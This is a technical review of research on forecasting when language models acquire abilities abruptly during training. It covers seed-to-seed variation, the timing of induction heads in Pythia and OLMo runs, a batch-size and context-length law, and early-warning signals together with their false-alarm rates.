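The average score rises by 17 percentage points with each increase in size, but the most common score stays the same from the small to the medium size and then rises by 85 points at the large size. If a laboratory had only one run per size, drawn at random from these ten, it would have a 48% chance of seeing one clean jump, at either the medium or the large size. It would have a 19% chance of seeing no success at any size and a 5% chance of seeing success at all three. In the remaining 28% of cases, a larger model would do worse than a smaller one.

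Ten seeds are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%.

Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy on a counting task first fell and then rose as they widened the network. Among successful runs, accuracy kept improving with width, so the dip came from a lower chance of success.

Zhao and colleagues found two clusters even when they scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which changes continuously with the network's probabilities. The clusters therefore don't depend on using an all-or-nothing score, which Schaeffer and colleagues argue can create a jump.

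A run in the low cluster, however, may have left its plateau long ago and learned a solution that doesn't extend to longer inputs. Zhao and colleagues trained the networks until they had converged on the training lengths. On the counting task, one-layer networks were almost perfect at lengths up to 30, but all failed at length 60. Their grammar task, in which a network turns statements into questions, shows this even more clearly. Of 80 six-layer networks, most scored 100% on sentences that distinguish the correct rule from a simpler one, and some scored 0%. Those at 0% had consistently learned to move the first auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" became a question beginning with "Doesn't".

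The experiments with pretrained language models have a different weakness. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and trained them further on news text mixed with questions from the MMLU exam. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When 10% of the data were exam questions, some copies of the half-billion-parameter model scored near zero and the others scored 25% or more. Every copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or better. But guessing among four options gives 25%, so the gap between the low and high scores mainly reflects whether a model answers in the required format.

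These results support the claim that the seed can determine which solution a network learns. They are weaker evidence about timing, because Zhao and colleagues compared the runs at the end of training. A run that would have succeeded later counts as a failure, as happened to three of the ten default runs in Hoffmann and colleagues' image task, which missed the cutoff.

### Dating the jump in fifty language models

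Baherwani and colleagues measured timing in Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using ten runs at each size. Each run lasted 143,000 steps of about 2 million tokens, with checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps and additional ones near the start.

The main test was a single prompt, a string of tokens followed by the same string without its last token. The skill counted as having emerged if the model's most probable next token at the final checkpoint was the correct one. Baherwani and colleagues dated the emergence to the midpoint between the first checkpoint that passed this test and the one before it. For skills that emerged after step 1,000, this date is accurate to within 500 steps. They found the first passing checkpoint by repeatedly halving the search range, which takes about eight tests instead of 154. This method would fail if a model acquired the skill, lost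 it and acquired it again, but they report that this didn't happen.

The timing of learning varied between runs of the same model size, though larger models learned earlier on average. All ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, but this doesn't show that success is certain. If one run in five failed, ten runs at a given size would still all succeed about 11% of the time.

Results were similar for three other prompts. In the first, the model had to complete a word that had appeared earlier in the text, and even small models learned this early. In the second, it had to give the next entry in a numbered list. In the third, it had to choose which of two names correctly finished a sentence, and in many runs, models with around 124 million parameters never learned to do this.

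Some of the spread may come from the choice of prompt. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several strings on the copying task, the jump came at different steps for different strings, even within one run, so a run that looks late on one string might look early on another. Their comparison covers only seven of the ten largest models because it excludes runs that failed on any of the strings. Measuring each run's timing as an average over many strings would show how much of the spread comes from the seed.

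### Moving later attention into an earlier checkpoint

The patching test by Baherwani and colleagues suggests that attention is the part of the network that develops late. Inserting attention maps from just after the jump into 16 heads of the preceding checkpoint restored most of the missing probability, even though the values and all the later layers still came from the earlier checkpoint.

In one run, two of the 16 heads spread their attention roughly evenly before the jump. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token to copy. In the task with two names, a head that had put much of its attention on the wrong name moved most of it to the right one.

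Before ranking the heads, they discarded any whose attention to the first token had increased from every position. Heads often attend to the first token when no other token is relevant, and in early checkpoints such heads would otherwise have filled many of the top ranks.

For these prompts, the random timing of the jump seems to be largely a matter of when several heads develop their patterns. Which heads are involved is less certain. For two different strings in the same run, the top 16 heads overlapped by 23% on average (shared heads divided by distinct heads across the two lists), compared with about 5% for random choice. In the run with the least overlap, the figure was 7%.

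Baherwani and colleagues note that the skills they studied are elementary and that their models have fewer than a billion parameters. Within this range, larger models succeeded more reliably, so the spread could be much smaller in today's largest models, or it could reappear there for harder skills.

### Parts of training that hardly vary

In other measurements on the same family of models, timing varied little between seeds. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked previous-token heads in four of the five sizes. For each checkpoint, Trott found the head that gave the largest share of its attention to the preceding token, averaged over sentences from ten stories. This share rose sharply between about steps 512 and 2,000 at all four sizes. The curves of different seeds at the same size had an average correlation of 0.99. The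 layer in which the head formed varied much more than the timing.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, who trained 45 of the 50 runs, also found mostly consistent progress. They divided each run into phases using statistics of its weights, such as their average size and variance. At 160 million parameters, the first change of phase came at step 2,000 in every run. At 14 million, it came at step 5,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 700. The largest size was an exception, with an average of 18,000 and a standard deviation of 22,600, even without two unstable runs whose loss had spiked.

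The timing of induction heads also seems consistent across runs with the same settings. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* reports little variation across three seeds for each of six combinations of batch size and context length, though a rare late run could easily fail to appear in only three seeds.

Previous-token heads form on schedule, but copying, which depends on them, doesn't. This may be partly because the two are measured differently. Trott took the strongest head in the whole model and averaged over many sentences, whereas a single prompt requires particular heads to work together and their answer to score higher than every other candidate. A strong previous-token head may also be of no use if the copying head can't use its output, for example because the previous-token head is in a later layer. So a forecast of the timing probably has a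 narrow range for a common component and a wide one for a specific answer.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models' predictions first became more alike, then less alike. In larger models they later slowly became more alike again, but in small models they did not. The models agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones.

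### More heads, more chances

Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the pattern independently, so a model with more heads is more likely to contain one that finds it. If each head had a 2% chance of finding it by the end of training, a model with 25 heads would have a 40% chance of success, and one with 400 heads would have a 99.97% chance. This would explain why larger models succeed more reliably and earlier.

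The evidence that adding heads improves learning comes from the synthetic tasks. In the Pythia family, the number of heads grows together with width and depth, so those results can't isolate the effect of heads. Heads also don't learn independently, because they train on the same error and one head's success changes the gradient for the others. Barak and colleagues' parity networks didn't behave like a collection of separate random searches.

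### Random batches that push the network out of a trap

A second explanation is that the randomness comes from how the training data is sampled. Each batch is a random sample, so the direction of a gradient step differs randomly from the average over all the data. If the parameters are in a local minimum, where every small change raises the average loss, only these random differences can move them out of it.

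Physics has a standard law for escapes of this kind. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, apply it to training. The strength of the noise is proportional to the learning rate $\eta$ divided by the batch size $B$, so the average waiting time $\tau$ should follow

$$\ln \tau = \ln \tau_0 + c\,\frac{B}{\eta}$$

where $c$ depends on the height of the barrier. Suppose that halving the learning rate makes the wait ten times as long. Halving it again then makes the wait another hundred times as long. On a plateau where the parameters drift slowly along a small gradient, as in Zucchet and colleagues' model, halving the learning rate would only double the number of steps each time.

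Ersoy and Wiesner tested the law on a three-layer linear network without attention, which had to learn two features. They first trained it with a penalty on large weights strong enough to make it lose the weaker feature. They then reduced the penalty to a level at which learning both features was better, but the network stayed trapped for about 5,500 epochs before escaping abruptly. Across five learning rates, with 50 seeds each, the logarithm of the waiting time was very close to linear in $B/\eta$ ($R^2 = 0.991$). With only 25 training examples, escape from a similar trap also produced a late fall in test error that resembled grokking.

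The straight line is good evidence for noise-driven escape in this network, but much weaker evidence that transformers leave plateaus the same way. The same network solved the task in about ten epochs when it started from ordinary random weights, so it was trapped only because the researchers had put it in the trap. They varied the learning rate but kept the batch size at 64, so they did not test the effect of batch size, the other half of the ratio. The slope of the line also implies a barrier about fifty times as high as the one they calculated from the loss. They attribute the difference to the many other directions in which the parameters can move. But in their formula that correction adds the same amount to $\ln \tau$ at every learning rate, so it would shift the line without changing its slope.

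If this mechanism did operate in transformers, it would severely limit forecasts of when a plateau will end. When an escape is rare, its chance is about the same at every step, however long the network has been on the plateau. If escape took 1,000 steps on average, 5% of runs would escape within 51 steps and another 5% would still be on the plateau after 3,000. Barak and colleagues' parity networks didn't show this pattern, since none of a million runs finished far ahead of the typical time.

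### What the initial weights decide

The remaining source of randomness is the network's starting point. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) studied how it affects the outcome when a network can solve a task in several ways. Their three-layer transformer has one head per layer and learns a task that requires an induction head. The previous-token head has to be in an earlier layer than the induction head, so the network can use layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3.

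They proved that, under certain assumptions about the data and the architecture, training that starts within a small set of interpretable weight patterns never leaves it. They could therefore describe the competition between the three circuits with seven numbers. They gave random starting values to two of these numbers and set the other five to zero. One of the two sets how strongly layer 2 matches tokens using layer 1's record, and the other sets how strongly layer 3 matches them using layer 2's record. They then trained several thousand networks.

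The starting values determined which of the three circuits the network learned. A tiny change in these values could switch the network from the circuit in layers 2 and 3 to one of the other two if the values were near the boundary between those outcomes. The boundary between the other two circuits was blurred, probably because both have their previous-token head in layer 1, so early progress on one also helps the other.

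Whether a circuit won could depend on its rivals' initial weights as well as its own. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 also needed a large starting value for the second number, which belongs to its rival in layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues suggest that this rival suppresses the circuit in layers 1 and 3, which lets the circuit in layers 1 and 2 win. So even in a network with seven adjustable numbers, it is hard to predict the winner from the initial weights. The experiment also shows only which circuit wins, not when. All three circuits solve the task, and they might take equally long to form.

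Baherwani and colleagues found some evidence that a model's starting weights affect when it learns a skill. Before training models with 160 million parameters on text, they trained them briefly on artificial sequences, either nested brackets or the output of cellular automata. Across four seeds, these models learned to complete a repeated word earlier than models that started from random weights, even counting the tokens from the brief training. The brief training did not consistently help with numbered lists, and four seeds are few when runs vary this much.

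Ordinary differences between random starting points may matter less. In the model with two multiplied parameters described by Nam and colleagues, the product reaches half its target at time 3.9 if both parameters start at 0.02, at 4.6 if they start at 0.01, and at 6.9 if they start at 0.001. Reducing the starting values tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001, thus lengthens the wait by only half. Plateaus of this kind would end within a fairly narrow range of times unless something else widens it, possibly the learning-rate schedule. In the Pythia runs, the learning rate shrinks for most of training, so a run that is slightly behind has to cover the remaining distance in smaller steps.

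The Pythia runs can't show whether the initial weights or the data matter more, because each new seed changes both. Researchers could separate the two effects by training every combination of, say, ten sets of initial weights and ten data orders. Barak and colleagues' parity networks finished learning at similar times when they started from the same weights, even with different data. If the same were true of language models, most of the chance variation in timing would be determined before the first training step, and a forecast could in principle use the initial weights as well as the settings. If the timing depended on the data order instead, or on neither, a forecast would require measurements taken during training.

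## Forecasting the jump from the training settings

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider fitted a formula that predicts fairly well when induction heads appear. It uses only two settings chosen before training, the batch size and the context length (the number of tokens in each training sequence).

### The law and how well it fits

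They trained GPT-2-style models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text. Batch sizes ranged from 4 to 512 sequences and context lengths from 4 to 2,048 tokens. They also included six Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, for a total of 35 models that formed induction heads.

To find when the heads formed, they gave each checkpoint a random sequence of up to 50 tokens twice in a row. A head's prefix-matching score is the average attention weight it puts, from each token in the second copy, on the token that came after it in the first. For each model, they plotted the best head's score over training, fitted three connected straight lines to the curve (flat, rising, flat again) and took the point where the first two lines meet as the onset.

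The number of gradient steps, or updates, before the onset follows

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

where $B$ is the batch size and $C$ the context length. The numerator is about 574,000. For $B = 16$ and $C = 1{,}024$, the denominator is $2.79 \times 73.5 = 205$, which gives about 2,800 updates. Each update covers 16,384 tokens, so the heads should appear after about 46 million tokens. For $B = 512$ and the same context length, the formula gives about 780 updates, or 407 million tokens.

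Aoyama and colleagues trained models with three seeds at six combinations of settings, which allows a comparison with the formula:

| Batch size | Context length | Predicted updates | Observed updates | Typical variation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 15% |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 16% |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 7% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 2% |
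| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 5% |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 8% |

The training settings change the wait before the jump by a factor of 25, and the seed changes it by a few percent to about 16%. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) also reports modest variation between seeds, in a larger experiment. All 30 of its small transformers, trained with identical settings on an artificial language, acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

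The law's headline correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts overstates how well the law predicts. The token count is the number of updates times $B$ times $C$, and $B$ and $C$ are known exactly, so they raise the correlation whatever the formula predicts. For the six settings in the table, a rule that predicted the same number of updates for every run would reach a correlation of 0.98 on logarithmic scales. A better test is to predict the number of updates for runs left out of the fit. On that test, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation, which is still very good for two settings.

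The forecast also depends on what counts as the onset. A separate fit to the models' accuracy at completing the repeated sequence gives an onset of about 9,200 updates for $B = 16$ and $C = 1{,}024$, more than three times as late as the onset for the attention score.

### Fewer updates but more tokens

According to the formula, doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by 23%. Each update processes twice as many tokens, so the total number of tokens rises by 55%.

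A larger batch averages out more of the random differences between examples, so each update has a more accurate direction. If random error were the only thing slowing training, doubling the batch size could halve the number of updates without changing the token count. If there were no random error, a larger batch would save no updates. The exponent of 0.37 lies between these two cases.

The benefit of increasing the batch size shrinks as batches get larger, however. In the three-seed runs, going from 16 to 128 sequences cut the updates by 70%, but going from 128 to 512 cut them by only 16%. A power law predicts the same percentage reduction for every doubling, so it can only approximate this flattening curve. For very large batches, it will tend to predict that the heads form earlier than they do. The Pythia models used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, for which the formula gives about 390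 updates. When Howe examined five sets of Pythia checkpoints, induction was absent at step 512 and had appeared in all five by the next checkpoint, at step 1,000.

The formula also has no term for the learning rate, which Aoyama and colleagues kept the same in all the models they trained. In Howe's small transformers, halving the learning rate made the gap between the previous-token head and induction 2.3 times as long, and halving the batch size had almost the same effect. That gap was a roughly constant share of the total wait, so the total must have grown by a similar factor. But the formula predicts an increase of only 29% when the batch size is halved, so its exponents may not apply to other models and data.

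### Why a longer context can help or hurt

The formula predicts that induction heads form earlier with longer contexts, but Zucchet and colleagues found that longer sequences lengthen the plateau, as their own escape-time formula predicts. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) also reports that induction heads form more slowly with longer contexts.

Aoyama and colleagues explain the difference by separating three effects of a longer context. Each update contains more tokens to learn from, each sequence contains more repeated word pairs, and the head has to find the right token among more distractors. In ordinary language modelling, the model learns from a prediction at every position, so the first two effects can outweigh the third. In Zucchet and colleagues' tasks, each sequence has only one answer to learn from, so extra tokens mostly add distractors.

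If this is right, the advantage of longer contexts should shrink once the first two effects level off. The table shows some sign of this. Going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens cut the observed updates by 11%, compared with the 35% the formula predicts. The researchers also saw hints of a later onset at their longest contexts but caution that this might not be systematic. Forecasting for a model with a much longer context would be risky.

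### Whether the heads form at all

On web text, no induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. Over 95% of web-text sequences that short contain no repeated pair of tokens, so a head that copies would do almost nothing to lower the loss. The short context alone can't be the reason, because Tom Lieberum reported, in a replication note published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, that induction was easy to learn on synthetic data with a context of four tokens.

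Aoyama and colleagues measure repetition with two numbers. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. Reliability is the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Only two of those repeats, A and E, are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

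They trained 60 models on artificial text with different combinations of the two. Reliability mattered more. With a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 90%, induction heads formed. With the figures swapped they did not, although both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs. The boundary between success and failure is roughly

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

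If 90% of tokens are repeats, a reliability of about 16% is enough. If only 1% are, it has to be about 89%.

This boundary doesn't work as a forecast for real text. In web-text sequences of 64 tokens, about 17% of tokens are repeats and their average reliability is 7%, far below the 30% the formula requires. Induction heads formed anyway. One likely reason is that reliability varies between tokens in real text, whereas every token in the artificial text had the same reliability. For example, a surname split into several tokens nearly always continues the same way, while the word "the" rarely does.

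The researchers varied the share of web-text sequences with a repeated pair, keeping the batch size and context length fixed. More repetition produced stronger heads. The heads also tended to appear earlier, as Zucchet and colleagues' theory predicts, but there were too few runs to be confident about the timing.

Even with very frequent and reliable repetition, no head reached a high prefix-matching score on artificial text generated by a rule in which the next token didn't depend on the current one. The researchers did detect some copying with other measures, and they don't know why the measures disagree.

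### Less regular capabilities

Baherwani and colleagues' results seem to contradict the law. In their Pythia runs, when a model learned a skill varied with the seed, and larger models learned earlier. Aoyama and colleagues found no effect of model size, though six of their models were also from the Pythia family.

Part of the explanation is that the two groups measured different things:

| Skill | Measure | Timing |
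|---|---|---|
| Induction head | Best head's attention on repeated random tokens | Between steps 512 and 1,000 in all the Pythia models Howe examined |
| Completing a repeated word | Right answer to one prompt | Early, even in small models |
| Continuing a numbered list | Right answer to one prompt | Earlier in larger models |
| Copying a string | Right answer to one prompt | Varies between seeds; some small models never learn it |
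| Choosing the right name | Right answer to one prompt | Often never, at around 124 million parameters |

An induction head can exist long before the model uses it to answer a particular prompt. Baherwani and colleagues trained their own 160-million-parameter models for 5,000 steps with the Pythia settings. The law predicts that induction heads begin to form well before step 1,000, and the models did learn to complete a repeated word. But none of them could copy the test string by the end of training. The researchers suspect this is because they used a different text collection from the original Pythia runs.

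The evidence that size has no effect is also imprecise. For a model ten times larger, the 95% confidence interval runs from 26% fewer updates to 33% more. Above 350 million parameters, all the evidence comes from Pythia models, which have the same batch size and context length. They also have no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so one model could take almost twice as long as another and still appear to jump at the same time.

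The formation of induction heads may be unusually predictable because ordinary text trains them constantly. In web-text sequences of 1,024 tokens, about 46% of tokens are repeats, and 14% of those are followed by the same token that followed an earlier occurrence. Copying that token would therefore predict the next one correctly at about 6% of all positions, or roughly 1,000 times in an update of 16 sequences. A skill that helps with one token in a million would come up about once in 60 updates. Its gradient would depend much more on which examples were in the batch, and other skills would dominate most updates.

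This explanation is plausible but untested. Researchers could train models from many random seeds on text with less and less repetition and measure whether the timing becomes more variable. Aoyama and colleagues' experiments on artificial text don't settle the question, because they recorded only whether the heads formed, not when. Other common attention patterns may be predictable too. In earlier work by Aoyama and Wilcox, batch size also affected when heads began to follow the grammatical structure of sentences.

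### Forecasts across model sizes

Most abilities have no comparable formula, so researchers extrapolate from smaller or less trained models. This is hardest when all those models still score at chance, because there is no trend to extend.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, got around this by fine-tuning the weaker models, which means training them further on examples of the task. After fine-tuning, a model can succeed at a stage when it would still fail if it only had a few examples in its prompt. The more examples it trains on, the earlier the ability appears. They described accuracy by

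$$\text{accuracy} = A\,\max\big(E(D) - L,\ 0\big) + b, \qquad E(D) = k\,(\ln D)^{\alpha} + c$$

where $L$ is the model's loss on general text and $D$ the number of fine-tuning examples. $E(D)$ is the loss below which accuracy starts to rise, $b$ is the accuracy before that, and the other letters are constants to fit. They fitted the curve to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model, then set $D$ to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should acquire the ability without fine-tuning.

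On four tasks, the researchers predicted the loss to within 0.1 nats of the true value, which they determined using models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. On MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they could predict the jump using models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it, and on two other tasks they needed about half. They also predicted that the Llama 2 family would begin to solve a hard set of programming problems at around 325 billion parameters, but they couldn't check this because its largest model had 70 billion.

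Later work has made forecasts more accurate but has not solved the problem of sudden jumps. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published results in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that performance followed a linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces fixed formulas with a neural network that learns to predict accuracy from the losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, its predictions were 44% better than those of the usual S-shaped curves.

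Another approach is to measure how well a model follows a solution that it could not yet write itself. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave models worked solutions and recorded, for instance, how often the next token was among the model's five best guesses. They used models of about 4 million parameters to rank 25 training datasets for a model with a billion parameters. The rankings were right about which of two datasets was better more than 85% of the time, and took about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute. Such a ranking helps in choosing data, but it doesn't predict when a particular skill will appear.

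Forecasts from small models can also be wrong if researchers train the models badly. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted trends in loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They found no usable trend when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings per model size, but with 256 the trend accurately predicted the loss of larger models. They warn that small errors add up in extrapolation. To link loss to abilities, they rely on earlier evidence that models with the same loss on the same training data have the same abilities.

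That may be true of average performance, but it is doubtful for single skills. Pythia models of the same size train on the same data and presumably end with similar losses, yet some of the smaller ones learned to copy the test string and others didn't. Zhao and colleagues found that the choice of seed can even determine whether the trend across model sizes looks smooth or sudden.

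## Forecasting the jump from signals inside the network

A formula based on the training settings gives the same forecast for every seed, so predicting when a particular run will jump requires measurements from that run. Howe tested this approach on induction, where the previous-token head forms before the induction head that depends on it. The appearance of the previous-token head could therefore be used to predict the jump.

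### What a forecast has to state

A useful forecast predicts when the jump will happen, with an interval around that time, and comes early enough to act on. Howe measures the lead time, the number of training steps between the alarm and the jump. An alarm after the jump scores zero, and a run that jumps without an alarm counts as a miss.

A forecaster also needs a known rate of false alarms, meaning alarms in runs where the capability never arrives. Such runs are hard to find, because a run that ended without a jump might have jumped with more training. Howe built runs in which induction could not form, either by removing all repetition from the data or by using a model with a single layer.

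A lower alarm threshold gives earlier warnings but more false ones, so neither lead time nor the false-alarm rate means much alone. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026), a study of financial securities, states that "an alert system cannot be summarised by one number". It sets the threshold on earlier data to allow a chosen number of false alerts, then reports the share of events caught and the warning time. At about one false alert per security per year, one model caught 24% of events, with a median warning of 5.9 trading days. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) instead fixes the share of icing events caught and compares false alarms and lead time.

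The right balance between missed warnings and false alarms depends on how much harm each does. Barez and colleagues give the example of forecasting whether a model will memorise a private text. A missed warning is worse in this case, because it leads to training a full model that leaks the text, whereas a false alarm wastes only a trial run that uses little compute.

### The previous-token head as an alarm

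Howe's main test used the 30 small two-layer transformers mentioned earlier, which differed only in their seeds. In their artificial language, each token depended on the one before it, and passages recurred at varying distances. Induction counted as learned once repetition improved the model's predictions by at least 2 nats in two consecutive evaluations. The alarm went off when the first layer's previous-token score, which measures attention to the preceding token, reached 0.10.

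| Signal | Rank correlation with the time of induction | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token score reaches 0.10 | 0.977 | 975 |
| Training loss falls below the best threshold | 0.977 | 50 |
| Gradual improvement in copying before the jump | −0.03 | – |

A rank correlation of 1 means that the alarms come in the same order as the events. The previous-token head and the loss ordered the runs equally well, even though Howe chose the loss threshold in hindsight to make the loss perform as well as possible. But the loss crosses its threshold after the jump has begun, and in at least one run it did so 25 steps too late. An alarm that always went off at the moment of the jump would have a perfect rank correlation but give no warning. Howe had planned to compare the signals by correlation alone and reports that this was a mistake.

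The alarm came 825 to 1,125 steps before induction, a lead of about 15% of the time until induction. Howe used 15 of the runs to measure how much the lead varied, then forecast induction with a 300-step interval meant to contain it in 90% of runs. The interval contained it in all 15 remaining runs, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 82%.

All 30 events fell within a range of 1,750 steps, so someone who knew only the settings could have predicted this range for every run. The alarm narrowed that range to 300 steps.

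### New configurations and the 1.19 rule

Howe then fixed the rule, published it and tested it once on each of two new configurations. A later third test used a different rule.

| Test | Rule | Events inside the interval | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds, same settings | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Wider network, less repetition | Same | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
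| New artificial language | Same | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time | 5 of 5 | None |

The second rule was necessary because halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubles the lead. The original rule worked for the first two configurations because they happened not to change the pace of training much.

Across 80 runs with different settings and languages, the alarm came at a median of 84.3% of the way to the event, so the event comes at about 1.19 times the alarm time. The individual figures ranged from 74% to 90%, and the interval of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time covers almost exactly that range.

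Part of this regularity may be unsurprising, because a lower learning rate that slows every stage of learning by the same factor leaves the ratio between two stages unchanged. The ratio also held for a different language and a wider network, which is more interesting. Howe doesn't know why the alarm comes so late, but suggests that different skills compete for the gradient.

The 1.19 rule is also much less precise. If the alarm goes off at step 5,500, the rule predicts an event between about steps 6,100 and 7,500, an interval about 80% as wide as the full range of events in the original 30 runs. The rule hardly improves on that range for a configuration researchers have already run many times, so it is useful mainly in new settings, where nobody knows the usual range yet.

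### False alarms when the head has another use

In the original language, attending to the previous token helped a network only when text repeated. Without repetition, the previous-token head never formed and the previous-token score stayed at or below 0.061, so it was easy to avoid false alarms.

Howe next designed a "trap" language in which the token before the current one helps to predict the next token, even without repetition. In ten runs on this language, the model had no way to learn induction, but the previous-token head still formed in every run, and every run produced a false alarm between steps 650 and 4,400.

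A combined signal fixed this by requiring both the previous-token head and some early improvement in copying at the same evaluation. Howe had specified this rule before the runs, and it raised no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs that could learn induction, it put the events in exactly the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Neither part was reliable alone, because the copying measure also gave brief false alarms in two runs.

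Zero false alarms in ten runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 26%. Across all 33 blocked runs in the study, the corresponding limit is about 9%. Howe calls the false-alarm rates "certified", which is too strong a word when the limits are this high.

Ordinary text is probably closer to the trap language than to the original one, because looking one token back helps a model predict common phrases whether or not anything repeats. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a small language model in which some heads began attending more to the previous token while the model was learning common phrases, well before induction appeared.

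### Signals for grokking that failed

Before turning to language models, Howe tried to forecast grokking in 466 runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digits. In grokking, the network already fits its training data before the jump, so signals tested there may not carry over to loss plateaus. The failed forecasts still offer lessons about using such signals as alarms.

On the digits, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the wait, with no false alarms on blocked runs. The combined forecaster failed when Howe changed the training, for instance by holding the overall size of the weights at a level where ordinary runs never generalise. The size of the weights had predicted the timing well by itself in ordinary runs, but its median warning fell to zero under the changed training.

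The intervention changed the size of the weights, which the forecaster had used to rule out false alarms. A simpler probe of what the network had learned still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning but was more prone to false alarms. Howe got the best compromise by combining this probe with limits on the weights taken from earlier work instead of fitted to the data. This gave 12,400 steps of warning under the changed training. Thresholds fitted on one kind of task did not work on the other.

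On the modular arithmetic runs, no forecaster kept its false alarm rate to 5%. Some blocked runs had developed much of the right internal structure and showed more signs of progress than successful runs did before their jump.

The most striking signal came from a probe that needed no labels and used only the spectrum of the network's internal vectors. In the first tests, it gave 34,200 steps of warning. On new runs, it raised false alarms. Further analysis showed that it had mostly been detecting Howe's own interventions, so the long warning time wasn't real.

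### Public checkpoints

Howe also looked for this order of events in models that other groups had trained. In the five sets of Pythia checkpoints, the previous-token score had reached 0.37, about ten times its starting level, at the last checkpoint before induction appeared. Repetition improved the models' predictions by 0.02 nats at that checkpoint and by 9.7 nats at the next.

The two generations of OLMo models gave similar results:

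| Model | Tokens seen | Previous-token score | Gain from repetition | Tokens at the checkpoint where induction had appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.71 nats | 12 billion |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion | 0.22 | −0.14 nats | 21 billion |

These results are evidence that the same order of events holds in larger models and on ordinary text. They give little information about lead time, because the OLMo-2 checkpoints are 20 billion tokens apart and induction could have appeared at any point between two of them. They also don't include any runs in which induction was impossible, so they can't provide a false-alarm rate.

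The induction score of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model later fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens, so the model lost much of its induction ability. A forecast of when a skill first appears therefore doesn't guarantee that the finished model will have it.

The Pythia runs with ten seeds per size can be used to test forecasts for individual runs on some skills, such as copying a particular string, but their checkpoints are too sparse to do this for induction itself. These runs are an exception to Howe's argument that public checkpoints can't be used to test such forecasts because they contain only one run per configuration. The previous-token head would probably be a poor predictor of when a run learns to copy, because the head's timing hardly varied between seeds while the timing of copying varied widely.

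The main reason for caution about Howe's result is that the timing of the event varied little across seeds in the main experiment. The latest event came 1.31 times as late as the earliest, just above the minimum ratio of 1.30 that Howe had required for the test to count. Forecasting may be much harder where the timing varies more. The experiments also cover only one skill in two-layer networks, and the alarm depends on earlier research that established how induction works.

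The study also has only one author. Howe committed the predictions to a public code repository before each test and reports the ones that failed, which makes selective reporting less likely. But no outside body registered the predictions, and nobody else has yet published a replication.

### Loss oscillations and spectra

Researchers have proposed several signals that don't require knowing the mechanism in advance. Most of this work is about grokking.

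Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic over a grid of learning rates and weight-decay strengths, and measured how strongly the training loss oscillated in the first 400 steps. Runs with stronger oscillations were more likely to generalise within 10,000 steps. The signal comes early, since generalisation could take about 7,000 steps, but it predicts only whether a run will grok, not when. Notsawo and colleagues give no interval or false-alarm rate. The oscillations may also partly reflect the learning rate and weight decay, which the researcher already knows.

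In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) reported false alarms. They tracked the probabilities that a transformer gave to the right answers on 100 training examples, and fitted a simple linear rule to how these probabilities changed over short windows of training. A poor fit suggests that the network is reorganising, so they raised an alarm when the fit's error exceeded a multiple of the run's usual level.

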